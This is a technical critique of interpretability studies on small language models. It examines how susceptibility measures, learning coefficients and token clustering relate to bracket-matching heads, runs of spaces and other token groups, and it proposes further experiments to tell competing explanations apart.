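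| Head | Bracket-like share of the 1,000 tokens most affected by ablation | What it mainly helps to predict | Where it attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:5 | 98% | Closing brackets, quotation marks and similar symbols | The matching opening symbol |
| 1:3 | 43.2% | The second half of word pairs, and one kind of quotation mark | The matching opening word or symbol |
| 0:7 | 23.4% | Much the same symbols as 1:5, plus other common sequences | Spread over many tokens |

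The figure for 0:7 is probably too low, since the program's test for closing quotation marks was sometimes too strict and missed real ones.

These percentages describe which kinds of token a head affects most, and a head could score 98 per cent while making little difference to the loss. To see how large the effect was, Wang and colleagues wrote synthetic sentences containing parentheses and replaced the output of head 1:5 with its average. The loss on the closing parenthesis rose sharply, but they show the increase only as a curve over training, without a summary figure.

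Wang and colleagues also tested whether head 1:5 depends on heads in layer 0, a possibility suggested by a developmental signal. They had estimated each head's LLC on text predictions from a one-layer transformer, which can learn only fairly simple sequences. From about stage LM3, these LLCs fell for the multigram heads in layer 0 and rose for those in layer 1. They guessed that the layer 0 heads were shifting from simple sequences to supporting heads such as 1:5.

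They tested this with path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates one route through the network. They ran the model with the layer 0 multigram heads ablated, saved the output of 1:5, and inserted it into an otherwise normal run, so that any damage had to come through 1:5. The loss rose when the model had to close a quotation inside parentheses, and the rise appeared at about the stage of training they expected. With a single pair of parentheses, the effect was small by the end of training. So 1:5 seems to close simple brackets largely without the multigram heads but to rely on them for nested ones. However, they ablated all five multigram heads together, so the result doesn't show that 1:5 relies on 0:7 in particular.

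The shapes of the LLC curves provide further, though modest, evidence. When Wang and colleagues divided the layer 1 heads into four groups, three of their four clustering algorithms put 1:3 with 1:5. The same three algorithms put the two induction heads together and split the other six heads into pairs, and a random pairing of those six would put 1:3 with 1:5 one time in five.

### PC3 and closing brackets

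Baker and colleagues link these heads to the third principal component (PC3) of the response matrix. In both layers, closing brackets are prominent among the tokens with strongly negative PC3 scores. Five heads, including 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5, have positive loadings on PC3. A negative score combined with a positive loading means that these heads express closing brackets more than the other heads do, just as the induction heads express induction patterns in PC2.

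All three known bracket heads therefore have positive loadings, as expected. If the positive loadings had fallen on heads at random, with the same number in each layer, this would have happened about one time in 37. But that figure applies only if PC3 and closing brackets were chosen in advance. Baker and colleagues compared several components with six kinds of token and then looked for a matching mechanism, which made a chance match more likely.

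The tokens and the heads also match less closely than you would expect from the shared word "bracket". Baker and colleagues' token group contains closing brackets and combinations such as a bracket followed by a semicolon. Head 1:3 mostly helps with pairs such as "neither … nor", which are not in that group. Only head 1:5 clearly specialises in the tokens that PC3 picks out, though head 0:7 may also do so.

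The token group does not depend on matching either. A token belongs to it only because of its characters, so the bracket after the "a" in a list numbered "a), b), c)" counts even though it closes nothing. PC3 could reflect a general response to closing brackets, which often come at the end of a phrase or a line of code. Comparing the susceptibility of head 1:5 for matched and unmatched brackets would help distinguish this from a response to matching. If the head responds to matching, the values should be clearly more negative for matched brackets.

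#### The head that does not fit

Head 1:4 also has a positive loading on PC3, and Baker and colleagues call its role unclear. Ablation had linked it to phrases such as "prevent … from" and to web addresses, where "/" appears some way after "://". They suggest that such patterns could be seen as generalised brackets. But a definition that broad would arguably also include head 1:1, which helps to complete comparisons such as "more … than", and a category this flexible makes the match less informative. Alternatively, they suggest that 1:4 appears because PC3 also reflects patterns unrelated to brackets. This seems at least as likely, especially since the LLC curves of 1:4 resemble those of 1:0 more than those of the bracket heads. They do not discuss the fifth head with a positive loading.

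#### How far PC3 stands out

PC3 explains 0.73 per cent of the variance in layer 0 and 0.11 per cent in layer 1. Some component has to come third, so its size needs a point of comparison. Each layer's eight heads give eight components. After PC1 and PC2, six components share what is left, and PC3, as the largest of them, must explain at least the average. The same reasoning gives a minimum for PC2:

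| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| PC2, actual | 1.83% | 0.39% |
| PC2, minimum possible given PC1 | 0.67% | 0.12% |
| PC3, actual | 0.73% | 0.11% |
| PC3, minimum possible given PC1 and PC2 | 0.47% | 0.08% |

PC2 is about three times its minimum in both layers, while PC3 is only about one and a half times its own. When several components explain similar amounts of variance, small errors in the matrix can mix them, so it is less certain which heads and tokens load on each one. Drawing new samples of tokens changed the PC3 loadings only slightly, but that check, like the one for PC2, reused the same sampled weights.

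Other training runs would be a better check on PC3, and they supplied the most convincing evidence for PC2. Baker and colleagues plot PC3 for the other three seeds but claim agreement across seeds only for PC2. Those plots also can't be checked against known bracket heads, because Wang and colleagues identified none in the other seeds. Repeating the ablations there would take little work. If PC3 then picked out the bracket heads in each seed, even where their head numbers differed, the case for it would be much stronger.

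In a separate analysis of susceptibilities over training, Baker and colleagues found no bracket component. They write that PC3 seems "somewhat related" to the bracket heads, but that the match is less clear than the one between PC2 and the induction circuit.

This check is some evidence that, in language models generally, a group of closing brackets can reflect heads that help to close them. It is much weaker evidence that such heads can be inferred from the group alone, because the researchers knew about the bracket heads before they interpreted PC3. Someone who started with PC3 would have had five candidate heads, including one that mainly handles word pairs and two with no established connection to brackets.

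### Two rules that fit the same training data

The parenthesis experiment in *Patterning* begins with known alternatives. Wang and Murfet took the task and their initial set of trained models from earlier work by Li and colleagues. A small transformer reads a string of up to 40 parentheses and classifies it as correctly nested or not. If each opening parenthesis is a step up and each closing one is a step down, a correctly nested string ends at its starting height and never dips below it. A string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses also ends at its starting height, but it may dip below.

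The training data leave out every string that would distinguish these two rules:

| String | Equal counts | Correctly nested | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | Yes | Yes | Training, labelled true |
| `())(` | Yes | No | Test only |
| `(()(` | No | No | Training, labelled false |

A model can therefore classify all its training data correctly either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the counts. Its accuracy on the strings left out of training shows which rule it learned. The correct answer for all of these strings is false, so this out-of-distribution accuracy is near one for a model that checks nesting and near zero for a model that compares counts. Most models trained on the original data end up near one of these two values, and more of them compare counts than check nesting.

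Singular learning theory offers a way to influence this outcome. In Bayesian learning, the training data determine a probability distribution over weight settings. If two solutions fit the data equally well, the more probable one is the one with the lower LLC. For *n* training examples, and ignoring smaller terms,

$$\log \frac{P(\text{nested})}{P(\text{equal-count})} \approx (\lambda_{\text{equal-count}} - \lambda_{\text{nested}})\,\log n$$

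where λ is the LLC of each solution. The training set has 200,000 strings, so log *n* is about 12.2. An LLC difference of only 0.5 would then make the simpler solution about 450 times as probable. Real training uses gradient descent, which does not sample from this distribution. Wang and Murfet treat the correspondence between the two as a hypothesis with some support.

### Choosing strings by their susceptibility gap

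One could make the nested solution more likely by changing the training data to lower its LLC, raise the LLC of the equal-count solution, or both. Wang and Murfet used the susceptibility of the whole network, rather than of one head at a time, to find strings that would do this. A positive susceptibility for a string means giving it more weight should raise the LLC of the solution at which they measured it.

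What matters for the choice between rules is the susceptibility gap, the value at the equal-count solution minus the value at the nested one. A string with values of 5 and 2 has a gap of 3, so extra copies of it should favour nesting. Wang and Murfet derive the smallest reweighting of the data that would lower one LLC and raise the other by the same amount. If *a* and *c* are the sums of squared susceptibilities at the nested and equal-count solutions, and *b* is the sum of their products, the change in weight for each string is proportional to

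$$(a+b)\,\chi^{\text{equal-count}} - (b+c)\,\chi^{\text{nested}}$$

When *a* equals *c*, this is simply proportional to the gap.

They measured 1,024 training strings in 30 models. To approximate the nested solution, they averaged the three models with the highest out-of-distribution accuracy, all around 0.91. For the equal-count solution they averaged the three lowest, at 0.111, 0.001 and 0.000. The strings with the most extreme gaps included two recognisable types:

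- **Almost nested:** a correctly nested string with two extra closing parentheses at the end, such as `(()())))`. These should raise the LLC of the nested solution relative to the other.
- **Almost equal:** a string whose counts differ by two and whose path spends at least as many steps below its starting height as above it, such as `)())`. These should raise the LLC of the equal-count solution relative to the other.

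Choosing the almost-equal strings took some judgement. The most extreme strings in that direction were correctly nested and had no obvious pattern, so Wang and Murfet used incorrect strings that were nearly as extreme and easier to describe. They then used simple rules to generate thousands more of each type, without measuring the susceptibility of every new string.

For one dataset, they replaced 36,600 of the 100,000 incorrect strings with two copies each of 18,300 almost-nested ones. Only about 500 in 100,000 random strings are almost-nested, so this made them roughly 70 times as common. For the other dataset, they removed 67,100 incorrect strings and added four copies each of 19,000 almost-equal ones. That adds 76,000 strings, more than were removed, so taken literally these figures would leave the second dataset with about 9 per cent more incorrect strings than correct ones.

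### Retraining and the failed LLC prediction

Wang and Murfet checked the intervention in two ways. They estimated the LLCs of 15 existing models on each dataset to see whether the new data changed the two solutions as intended. They also trained 100 new models on each dataset, combining ten initialisations with ten data orderings.

| Training data | Intended LLC change | Measured LLC change | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy of new models |
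|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | Rise at nested solutions | Substantial rise at nested solutions, negligible change at equal-count ones | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | Rise at equal-count solutions | Fall at both, much larger at nested solutions | 0.497 |

With more almost-nested strings, all 100 new models learned to compare counts, as predicted. These near misses eliminated the nested solution, though they might have been expected to teach a network to check nesting more carefully, as a teacher's tricky counterexamples do. Because the result was not obvious, this experiment is better evidence for the usefulness of susceptibilities than the induction experiment, where a plain search for repeated text might have found suitable training tokens.

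With more almost-equal strings, behaviour again moved in the predicted direction, but by less. Wang and Murfet attribute the smaller effect to almost-equal strings already being fairly common in the original data. If every model had scored exactly zero or one, the change in the mean would correspond to about 19 more nested models in every 100. The 100 models share ten initialisations and ten orderings, so they are not 100 independent trials.

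The LLC prediction for this dataset failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the nested solution started with an LLC of 20 and the equal-count solution with 18. The plan was to raise the equal-count solution's LLC to about 21. Instead, both LLCs fell, to roughly 15 for the nested solution and 17 for the equal-count one. In both cases the nested solution has the lower LLC, so the theory predicts more nested models. Since the behaviour depends on the difference between the LLCs, predicting it correctly does not confirm the prediction for either LLC separately.

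Wang and Murfet suggest that the intervention was too large for a theory about infinitesimal changes, and it did make one type of string many times more common. The way they selected the strings could also explain the result. They ranked strings by the difference between the two susceptibilities, so a string with values of −1 at the equal-count solution and −4 at the nested one has the same gap of 3 as a string with 5 and 2. Adding strings like the first should lower both LLCs and lower the nested one more, which is what they measured. If the almost-equal strings were mostly of this kind, the linear theory was right, and it was a mistake to infer from the gap that the equal-count LLC would rise. Averaging the two susceptibilities separately over the selected strings would show whether this happened.

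The composition of the dataset could also have contributed, because replacing two thirds of the incorrect strings with repeated copies of one type makes the data less varied, which might lower the LLC of any solution. A dataset with the same amount of repetition but randomly chosen strings would have tested this and shown how much of the change in behaviour came from the choice of strings.

### From strings of parentheses to ordinary text

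The classifier experiment provides little direct evidence about how language models handle brackets. Its networks classify complete strings that contain one kind of bracket and no words, whereas a language model has to predict at each token whether a bracket closes and with which symbol. Wang and Murfet also knew from each model's test accuracy which rule it followed before they measured any susceptibilities. The signal helped them shift the balance between two known solutions, but they did not use it to discover either.

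The experiment does expose an ambiguity in how to interpret token groups in language models. Most published text and working code has correctly nested brackets, so a language model, like the classifier, could often succeed with a rule simpler than nesting. It might keep a rough count of open brackets, or rely on local cues such as the end of a quotation or a line of code. Any of these strategies could make closing brackets respond alike and form a group in the response matrix. The same ambiguity applies to the delimiter cluster that Wang and Murfet grew by adding long runs of closing braces to the training text. That cluster is arranged by the length of the run, not by whether the braces match.

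Telling the strategies apart requires text on which they lead to different predictions, such as nested brackets of different kinds. After an opening parenthesis and an opening quotation mark, a model that only counts open brackets would register that two symbols remain open but not which to close first. The path-patching result for 1:5 used text of this sort, so it is more informative about matching than PC3 is, although it covers only one arrangement of symbols. Deliberately misnested text, like the strings Li and colleagues kept for testing, would be a harder test. A language model that had learned to match brackets should favour the symbol that closes the most recent one still open, and ablating 1:5 should weaken that preference more than it weakens the general tendency to close brackets.

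## Runs of spaces: a token group with no known circuit

For brackets, ablation had identified the relevant heads before anyone interpreted PC3, but for runs of spaces, the token group was found first. In *Embryology*, Wang and colleagues noticed the group in a UMAP plot, named it the spacing fin and proposed that the model contains structure for counting spaces. They had no list of heads to compare it with, so most of the evidence for a mechanism comes from the susceptibilities.

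### How UMAP draws the tokens

UMAP is designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours in the original space, which here has one dimension for each attention head. Wang and colleagues standardised each head's susceptibilities, then applied UMAP to 260,000 tokens from 13 text collections. About 42,000 of these are spacing tokens, which consist entirely of spaces, newlines, tabs or similar characters. The resulting plot is long and thin because PC1 explains most of the variance. Tokens that most heads express lie towards one end, the "tail", and tokens that most heads suppress lie towards the other, the "head".

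Distances between far-apart groups in a UMAP plot mean little, and UMAP spreads points to a roughly even density even where the original data are tightly packed. The second distortion matters for the fin. When Wang and colleagues plotted the same data on the first three principal components, the fin disappeared and its tokens formed the densest visible cluster of spacing tokens. Those components explain 98.39 per cent of the variance, so whatever separates the fin probably lies mostly in the remaining 1.6 per cent.

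A difference that small can still be real, as PC2 was for induction, but the fin's size in the plot doesn't reliably show how unusual its tokens are. In later work on a larger model, Gordon and colleagues use UMAP only for illustration and base their claims on a separate clustering algorithm.

### How the fin develops

At step 900, spacing tokens are spread fairly evenly along the drawing. Their average susceptibility begins to fall in both layers around step 1,000, and they move towards the tail. By step 9,000, some have formed an island separate from the main body.

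The preceding text distinguishes the tokens in the island. Each is a spacing token that follows other spacing tokens, typically a space deep in a run of spaces. An ordinary space between two words is in the main body.

By step 17,500 the island has rejoined the body near the tail, where the ordinary single spaces are. Before training ends, its other side also attaches to a region of newlines. It now looks like a fin, with its tokens ordered by run length. Those near the body follow only a few spacing tokens, while some on the outer rim follow hundreds. The longest run in the sample has 665 spacing tokens before the one being predicted.

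This ordering holds on average, and the colours in the drawing distinguish short runs more finely than long ones. Wang and colleagues coloured tokens on a logarithmic scale, so going from one preceding space to three changes the colour as much as going from 12 to 25, and every token with 50 or more has the same colour. The drawing therefore supports a rough ordering by length, but not an exact count.

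They also measured the ordering without UMAP, by averaging each head's susceptibility over all spacing tokens with at least a given number of predecessors, from 1 to 80. The averages shift as the minimum rises, so the ordering isn't just an artifact of UMAP. However, these sets are nested, which can make an abrupt change look gradual. If the heads responded one way to every token with fewer than ten predecessors and another way to the rest, the average would still drift steadily as the minimum rose from one to ten, because the set would contain fewer and fewer tokens with under ten predecessors. Averaging over tokens with exactly five, ten or twenty predecessors would show whether the response changes gradually.

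### Checks on the settings and the other seeds

UMAP's most important setting is the number of neighbours it uses for each point, since too small a number can create false clusters. Wang and colleagues used 45, but also tried values from 15 up to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any feature that did not appear at every value. The island at step 9,000 remained separate when they raised the number to 125. Changing how tightly UMAP could pack neighbouring points made no substantial difference.

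So the fin is unlikely to be an artefact of UMAP's settings. These checks don't test the susceptibilities, though, because UMAP only rearranges the values it receives.

The other three seeds also have a fin at the end of training, but when and how it develops varies. An island forms early in seeds 1 and 2 but not in seeds 3 and 4. Wang and colleagues did not study the other seeds closely and don't know why they differ. If the island marks when a counting mechanism forms, then half of the models apparently acquired the mechanism without forming an island.

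Agreement across seeds is also weaker evidence here than it was for induction, because there are no known heads for the fin to match in each seed. All four models learned from the same kind of text, so a grouping that came from the text would probably also appear in all four.

### The case for counting

Wang and colleagues interpret the fin as a sign that the model distinguishes spacing tokens from one another and counts them. They have not yet explained the mechanism, which may involve many heads.

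They also think the tokenizer probably makes the fin more prominent. Its small vocabulary leaves many spaces as separate tokens, whereas a larger one would more often attach the space to the following word. Spacing tokens are the most common type in the code they sampled. A model with a different tokenizer might not treat them specially.

#### Would a count help prediction?

The data on run lengths raise a further doubt. The number of spacing tokens preceded by n others in a run falls roughly exponentially as n grows, so the chance that a run continues stays about the same however long it has lasted. On average, then, knowing the length of a run so far would barely help the model predict whether it will continue.

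A count could still be useful when combined with other information. In code, a line often has the same indentation as the line above, so a model that tracked both lengths could predict where the spaces end. But every token in the fin is a spacing token, so it continues or completes a run. A count would be most useful at the first word or symbol after the run, which isn't part of the fin.

#### Heads that already had a link to spaces

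Some independent evidence about spaces does exist, from the 2024 study of attention heads. By ablation and inspection of examples, Wang and colleagues linked four heads to spacing:

| Head | Link to spacing |
|---|---|
| 0:4 | Multiple spaces, alongside its role as a previous-token head |
| 0:7 | Double spaces and the starts of sentences |
| 1:1 and 1:2 | Consecutive spaces or newlines, and the tokens after them, in text with double spaces after full stops |

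This fits the suggestion that any mechanism is spread over several heads. However, most of these links concern double spaces, while the fin extends to runs of hundreds of spaces.

Head 0:0 is a more intriguing candidate. At step 8,500, shortly before the island appears in the drawings, it divides its attention among all the preceding single spaces. A head like this could help with counting. If it split its attention equally among the spaces and one fixed token, the fixed token would receive a quarter of the attention after three spaces and a tenth after nine. Later heads could use that share to measure the number of spaces.

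But 0:0 attends to spaces throughout the text, including those between words, so such a count would not be the length of the current run. The behaviour also largely disappears by the end of training, when the fin is still present and clearly ordered. *Embryology* does not compare the fin with any of these heads. A simple first test would be to ablate 0:0 at step 8,500 and check whether the island remains.

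### Removing one fin and growing another

In an appendix to *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet tested whether changing the training text could remove the spacing fin and create a similar one for closing braces. They chose both changes by looking at the UMAP plot, rather than calculating them from susceptibilities as in their main experiments, and describe the tests as sanity checks.

| Aim | Change to the training text | Text used to measure susceptibilities | Result |
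|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the spacing fin | Each run of spaces became one space, or one newline if newlines followed it | Original text | The fin's tokens moved towards the tail and spread out |
| Grow a delimiter fin | Each `}` had a 50 per cent chance of becoming a run of 1 to 50 | Modified text | A new fin grew from the head, ordered by the number of preceding delimiters |

The second change gave the text about 13 times as many closing braces as the original, because lengthened runs contain 25.5 braces on average.

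#### What the removal test adds

The removal test shows that the fin depends on training. Wang and Murfet measured both models on the original text, with its long runs of spaces intact, but only the model trained on such runs arranged them in a coherent order. A grouping that came from the text alone would have appeared in both models.

The result doesn't show what the original model had learned. The retrained model saw almost no long runs of spaces in training, so its predictions there may have been poor and erratic. That could scatter the tokens in the drawing even if the original model had no counting mechanism.

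The test losses are the only evidence from these experiments that doesn't come from susceptibilities. The retrained model had a slightly higher loss than the original model on the original text, but a nearly identical loss on text without runs of spaces. Wang and Murfet conclude that the extra loss probably comes from the runs. That is reasonable, but we would expect a model to do worse on a pattern missing from its training, with or without a dedicated mechanism for it.

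The intervention was not perfectly selective either. Average susceptibilities changed most for spacing tokens, as intended, but they also changed noticeably for numbers in both fin experiments.

#### What the delimiter fin adds

Wang and Murfet point out that creating structure is a harder test than destroying it. They predicted that long runs of braces would produce a fin ordered by length, and the prediction could have failed.

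However, they measured the new model only on text containing the extra braces, and did not report a plot of the original model's susceptibilities on the same text. If the original model also produced a delimiter fin, the fin would come from showing long runs to a model that already responds to repetition, not from the retraining. Without this comparison, the experiment can't separate the effect of the new training from the effect of the new test text.

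Both experiments took their intervention from the drawing and measured success mainly with susceptibilities. The induction experiment had attention scores as an independent outcome, but there is no equivalent here. The tests show that changing the data changes the fin in the expected direction, but not that the fin corresponds to a computation someone could find by other means.

### Three explanations for the fin

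#### A counting mechanism

The model may represent the length of a run, at least approximately, and use it to predict what comes next. This is the interpretation in *Embryology*. It would explain the ordering by length, and it fits both retraining results, since a model might learn to count only the tokens that occur in long runs in its training text.

#### A generic response to repeated tokens

The model may respond more strongly the longer any token has been repeating, without using the length for anything. The induction circuit might cause this. In a run of identical tokens, every earlier occurrence of the current token is followed by the same token, so an induction head would predict another repeat. The definition of an induction pattern would miss this, because it excludes newlines and very common pairs of tokens.

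The delimiter fin makes this explanation attractive, since braces and spaces share little except that they repeat. The removal test counts somewhat against it. Collapsing the spaces left tabs and other repeated characters in the training text, so a fully general response to repetition should have survived and still ordered runs of spaces. But runs of spaces may be so common that the model can't learn the response without them.

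#### A grouping inherited from the data

Tokens deep in runs of spaces may cluster because they occur in similar circumstances, as Gordon and colleagues' theory suggests. Long runs probably come disproportionately from code and tables, so an apparent response to run length could be a response to the kind of document.

Predictability could have the same effect. If the model becomes nearly certain that a long run will continue, its loss on the next space will be close to zero and small changes to the weights will barely affect it. A token with an almost fixed loss has a positive susceptibility in every head. Tokens deeper in a run would approach this common profile, so they would be ordered by length even without a component that tracks length. The dense cluster in the plot of principal components is consistent with this explanation. The roughly constant rate at which runs continue is inconsistent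 with it, although the model may be able to recognise long runs from other features of the document.

The delimiter fin is harder to explain this way. Wang and Murfet chose the length of each run at random, so length had no connection with the kind of document. Certainty also should not have grown steadily along the run, because a model that had learned the odds would assign another brace a probability of about 98 per cent after two braces and about 91 per cent after forty. Something in the retrained model therefore probably responds to run length itself, but the original model's spacing fin could still have a different cause.

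### Telling the explanations apart

The existing tests don't rule out any of the three explanations for spaces. They do make two simple versions less plausible, one in which the model responds to every kind of repetition without needing training on spaces, and one in which the grouping depends only on the text. That leaves some learned response associated with run length, and the main uncertainty is whether the model uses length to make predictions.

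Indented code offers a way to find out. Suppose one line begins with eight spaces and the next line has also reached eight. A model that compares the two lengths should now expect the spaces to stop. An experimenter could take the outputs of the suspected heads from four spaces into the second line and patch them in at eight. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Patching from four spaces into eight | Original model on long runs of braces |
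|---|---|---|
| Counting | Another space becomes much more likely, by an amount that depends on the line above | A fin only if the counter also works for braces |
| Generic repetition | Any change is similar for other repeated tokens and does not depend on the line above | A fin similar to the one for spaces |
| Inherited grouping | No consistent change tied to run length | Probably no fin ordered by length |

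The patching result would be the more decisive of the two because it tests whether the run's length affects the prediction. A null result would be harder to interpret, since patching a few heads might change little if the count is spread across most of the network.

The delimiter model can also be tested without intervening on its components. Ignoring braces that were already adjacent in the original text, a lengthened run has a 1 in 41 chance of stopping after ten braces and 1 in 11 after forty, and it always stops at fifty. If the model counts accurately, its predicted probability of stopping should rise in the same way, most steeply over the last few braces. If it only detects that a brace has been repeating for a long time, the probability should stay low even at fifty.

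## Token clusters in the Pythia models

The spacing fin was a single group of tokens in a very small model. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon and colleagues systematically searched a larger model and found 510 groups, many of them of brackets, quotation marks, indentation or formatting marks. No one had traced circuits for these groups beforehand.

Gordon and colleagues studied Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights and belongs to a family of openly released language models. They took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 text collections and computed a row of the response matrix for each token, 780,000 rows in all. Each row has 32 entries, one per component. The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, ten times as many as the three-million-weight model's. It includes single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, so a deep indentation that would have been part of the spacing fin in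 the smaller model is often one token in Pythia-14M.

### Conductance clustering

Gordon and colleagues standardise each column of the response matrix, then subtract each row's mean, which removes the response that all components share. They connect every token to its 45 nearest neighbours, weighting closer pairs more heavily. A cluster is a set of tokens with few connections to the rest of the graph.

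Conductance measures how well a set of tokens is separated from the rest, with lower values meaning better separation. It is the total weight of the connections that leave the set, divided by the volume of the set or of the tokens outside it, whichever is smaller. Volume is calculated by adding up the weights of every token's connections, so a connection between two tokens in the same set counts twice.

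Suppose A, B and C are asterisks that mean multiplication, and D, E and F are asterisks that mark italics. Connections link every pair within each trio and also link C to D. Each connection has a weight of 1.

| Set | Connections leaving | Divisor | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A, B | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 7 | 0.14 |
| A, B, C, D | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 2 | 2 | 1 |

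The algorithm picks a starting token at random and ranks the others by how often a random walk would visit them if it occasionally jumped back to the start. It then adds tokens one at a time in that order, as in the table, where the starting token is A, and keeps the set with the lowest conductance.

Most starting tokens in the real data lie in a dense main body with no natural boundary. From these tokens, the best set contains nearly everything the walk reached, so the algorithm discards it and starts from another token. It also discards sets of fewer than 20 tokens. As described in the paper, it accepts every other set, however high its conductance, so the 510 clusters may not all be sharply separated. They average 976 tokens each, so they cover at most 64 per cent of the sample.

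### Brackets, quotation marks and emphasis

Many clusters divide a single symbol by its use:

| Symbol | Use | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Opening parenthesis | After a function name, as in "p(n)" | C81, C95, C349 |
| Opening parenthesis | Before a multiple-choice option, as in "(a)" | C241, C316 |
| Asterisk | Multiplication | C15, C57 |
| Asterisk | Italics in Markdown, a plain-text formatting convention | C504 |
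| Underscore | Emphasis, and some subscripts | C167, C334 |
| Double quotation mark | Opening a quotation | C168, C174 |
| Double quotation mark | Closing a quotation | C69, C182, C372, C469 |

A language model wrote the cluster descriptions, and Gordon and colleagues reviewed them. They also checked 30 random members from each of 12 clusters. In most of these clusters, over 90 per cent of the sampled members fitted the theme. In C167, which has only 71 members, 25 of the 30 fitted.

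Gordon and colleagues argue that clusters follow a token's role in the computation rather than its surface identity. They think the separation of the two kinds of opening parenthesis suggests different computational mechanisms. But a model that responded only to pairs of adjacent tokens could also tell them apart, because a letter comes before the parenthesis in "p(n)", while white space usually comes before the one in "(a)". Both uses also come mainly from one collection of mathematics problems, which a program generated in a few rigid formats.

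The quotation marks have a similar problem. The tokenizer often merges an opening mark with the space before it, so opening and closing marks may already be different tokens.

Other clusters form sequences. In web pages, for example, separate clusters contain the opening angle bracket of a tag, the tag's name, its attributes and the closing tag. Gordon and colleagues suggest that such linked clusters correspond to interacting structure in the model. However, they link the clusters by where the tokens occur in the text, and don't show that one part of the network uses another's output.

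### The mode decomposition

Gordon and colleagues explain clusters by writing each susceptibility as a sum over patterns in the text. They illustrate the patterns with three equally common contexts that all end in a full stop. One is always followed by a capitalised word, one is always followed by a newline, and the third can be followed by either. If the third is evenly balanced, the probabilities are:

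| Next token | Capital context | Newline context | Ambiguous context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Newline | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first step is to split this table into modes, using the kind of decomposition that Wang and Murfet applied to the response matrix. Each mode pairs a pattern over contexts with a pattern over next tokens. Mode 1 treats all contexts alike and both next tokens alike. Mode 2 contrasts the capital context with the newline context, and capitalised words with newlines. The ambiguous context does not contribute to mode 2.

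The second step gives each token in context a set of weights, which Gordon and colleagues call propensities. Each weight is the context's loading on one mode multiplied by the next token's loading on the same mode or another. The capital context has a loading of 1.22 on mode 2 and the capitalised word has a loading of 0.71, so the weight for that pair is 0.87.

| Context and next token | Context 1, token 1 | Context 1, token 2 | Context 2, token 1 | Context 2, token 2 |
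|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital context, capitalised word | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Newline context, newline | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ambiguous context, capitalised word | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguous context, newline | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |

The table omits a third context pattern, which makes no difference to the next token's probability. All the numbers so far are calculated from the text alone, without a model.

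The third step brings in the model. For each pair of a context pattern α and a token pattern β, every component has a response, the covariance between its loss change and the part of the model's losses that lies along that pair. This response depends on the model but not on any particular token. The last step adds everything up:

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar{\chi}$$

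Here *s* is the weight from the text, χ with subscripts α and β is the list of the components' responses, and the final term is a constant that makes the average susceptibility zero.

Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, so the sum places them close together. But tokens with quite different weights can also end up close together if the model barely responds to the modes that distinguish them.

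Gordon and colleagues propose that a cluster forms around one shared mode with a strong response. This works best when the weights for matching pairs, such as context 2 with token 2, are much larger than the others, but their own example doesn't meet that condition. The first two rows of the table have the same weights for both matching pairs and differ only in their weights for the mismatched pairs. Yet in Pythia-14M, capitalised words after full stops and newlines after full stops fall into separate clusters. The formula is exact, but the idea that each cluster corresponds to one mode is a simplification.

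### Distinct clusters without distinct components

A cluster can show that the model is sensitive to a pattern even when no separate set of components handles that pattern. Suppose a model has two components and the text has two patterns. The components respond to pattern P with strengths 2 and 1, and to pattern Q with strengths 1 and 2. Leaving out the constant, the susceptibilities are:

| Token | Weight on P | Weight on Q | Component 1 | Component 2 |
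|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first two tokens form one cluster and the last two form another. But both components respond to both patterns, and removing either component could damage the model's predictions for all four tokens. The clusters differ only in the relative strength of the two components' responses.

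With only 32 components, the 510 clusters can't each have their own. But the components can combine in hundreds of different proportions, so some clusters could depend on distinctive combinations. Gordon and colleagues describe nearly every cluster but don't list the components that stand out in it. For induction, by contrast, the loadings on PC2 identified particular heads, which researchers could compare with the heads they already knew.

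### Matches with sparse-autoencoder features

To validate the clusters, Gordon and colleagues compared them with features from sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that researchers train to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$a \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

The vector *a* contains the activations at one token, and each *d* is a direction in the dictionary. Most of the coefficients *z* are zero. A feature is one of these directions together with its coefficient, and researchers interpret it by looking at the tokens where the coefficient is large. For example, a feature might be active mainly on opening parentheses after function names.

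No trained autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so Gordon and colleagues used existing ones for three layers of the larger Pythia-70M. Each layer's dictionary has 32,768 features. They took up to 30 members of each cluster and looked at a window of about 60 tokens around each one. A feature counted as unusually active on a member if its coefficient was at least 0.1 and at or above the 90th percentile for the window. A feature matched the cluster if it was unusually active on at least 80 per cent of those members. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 per cent) had a match.

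They also checked whether each matching feature was specific by applying the same activity test to members of 20 other clusters. Almost all the features were active on less than 5 per cent of those tokens. The feature matching C95, one of the function-call clusters, was active on 93.3 per cent of the cluster and 4.3 per cent of the comparison tokens.

#### The missing chance rate

The comparison shows that a matched feature is seldom active elsewhere, but Gordon and colleagues don't report how often an arbitrary group of tokens would match a feature by chance.

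Groups with the same next tokens as the real clusters, but with the occurrences drawn at random, would give a fairer chance rate than completely random mixtures of tokens. A random mixture would almost never match, because one feature would have to be unusually active on at least 24 of 30 unrelated tokens. Clusters C186 and C493, for example, both consist of "been" after forms of "have", and both have a match. If the autoencoder has a feature for "been", almost any collection of that word would match, including one chosen without susceptibilities.

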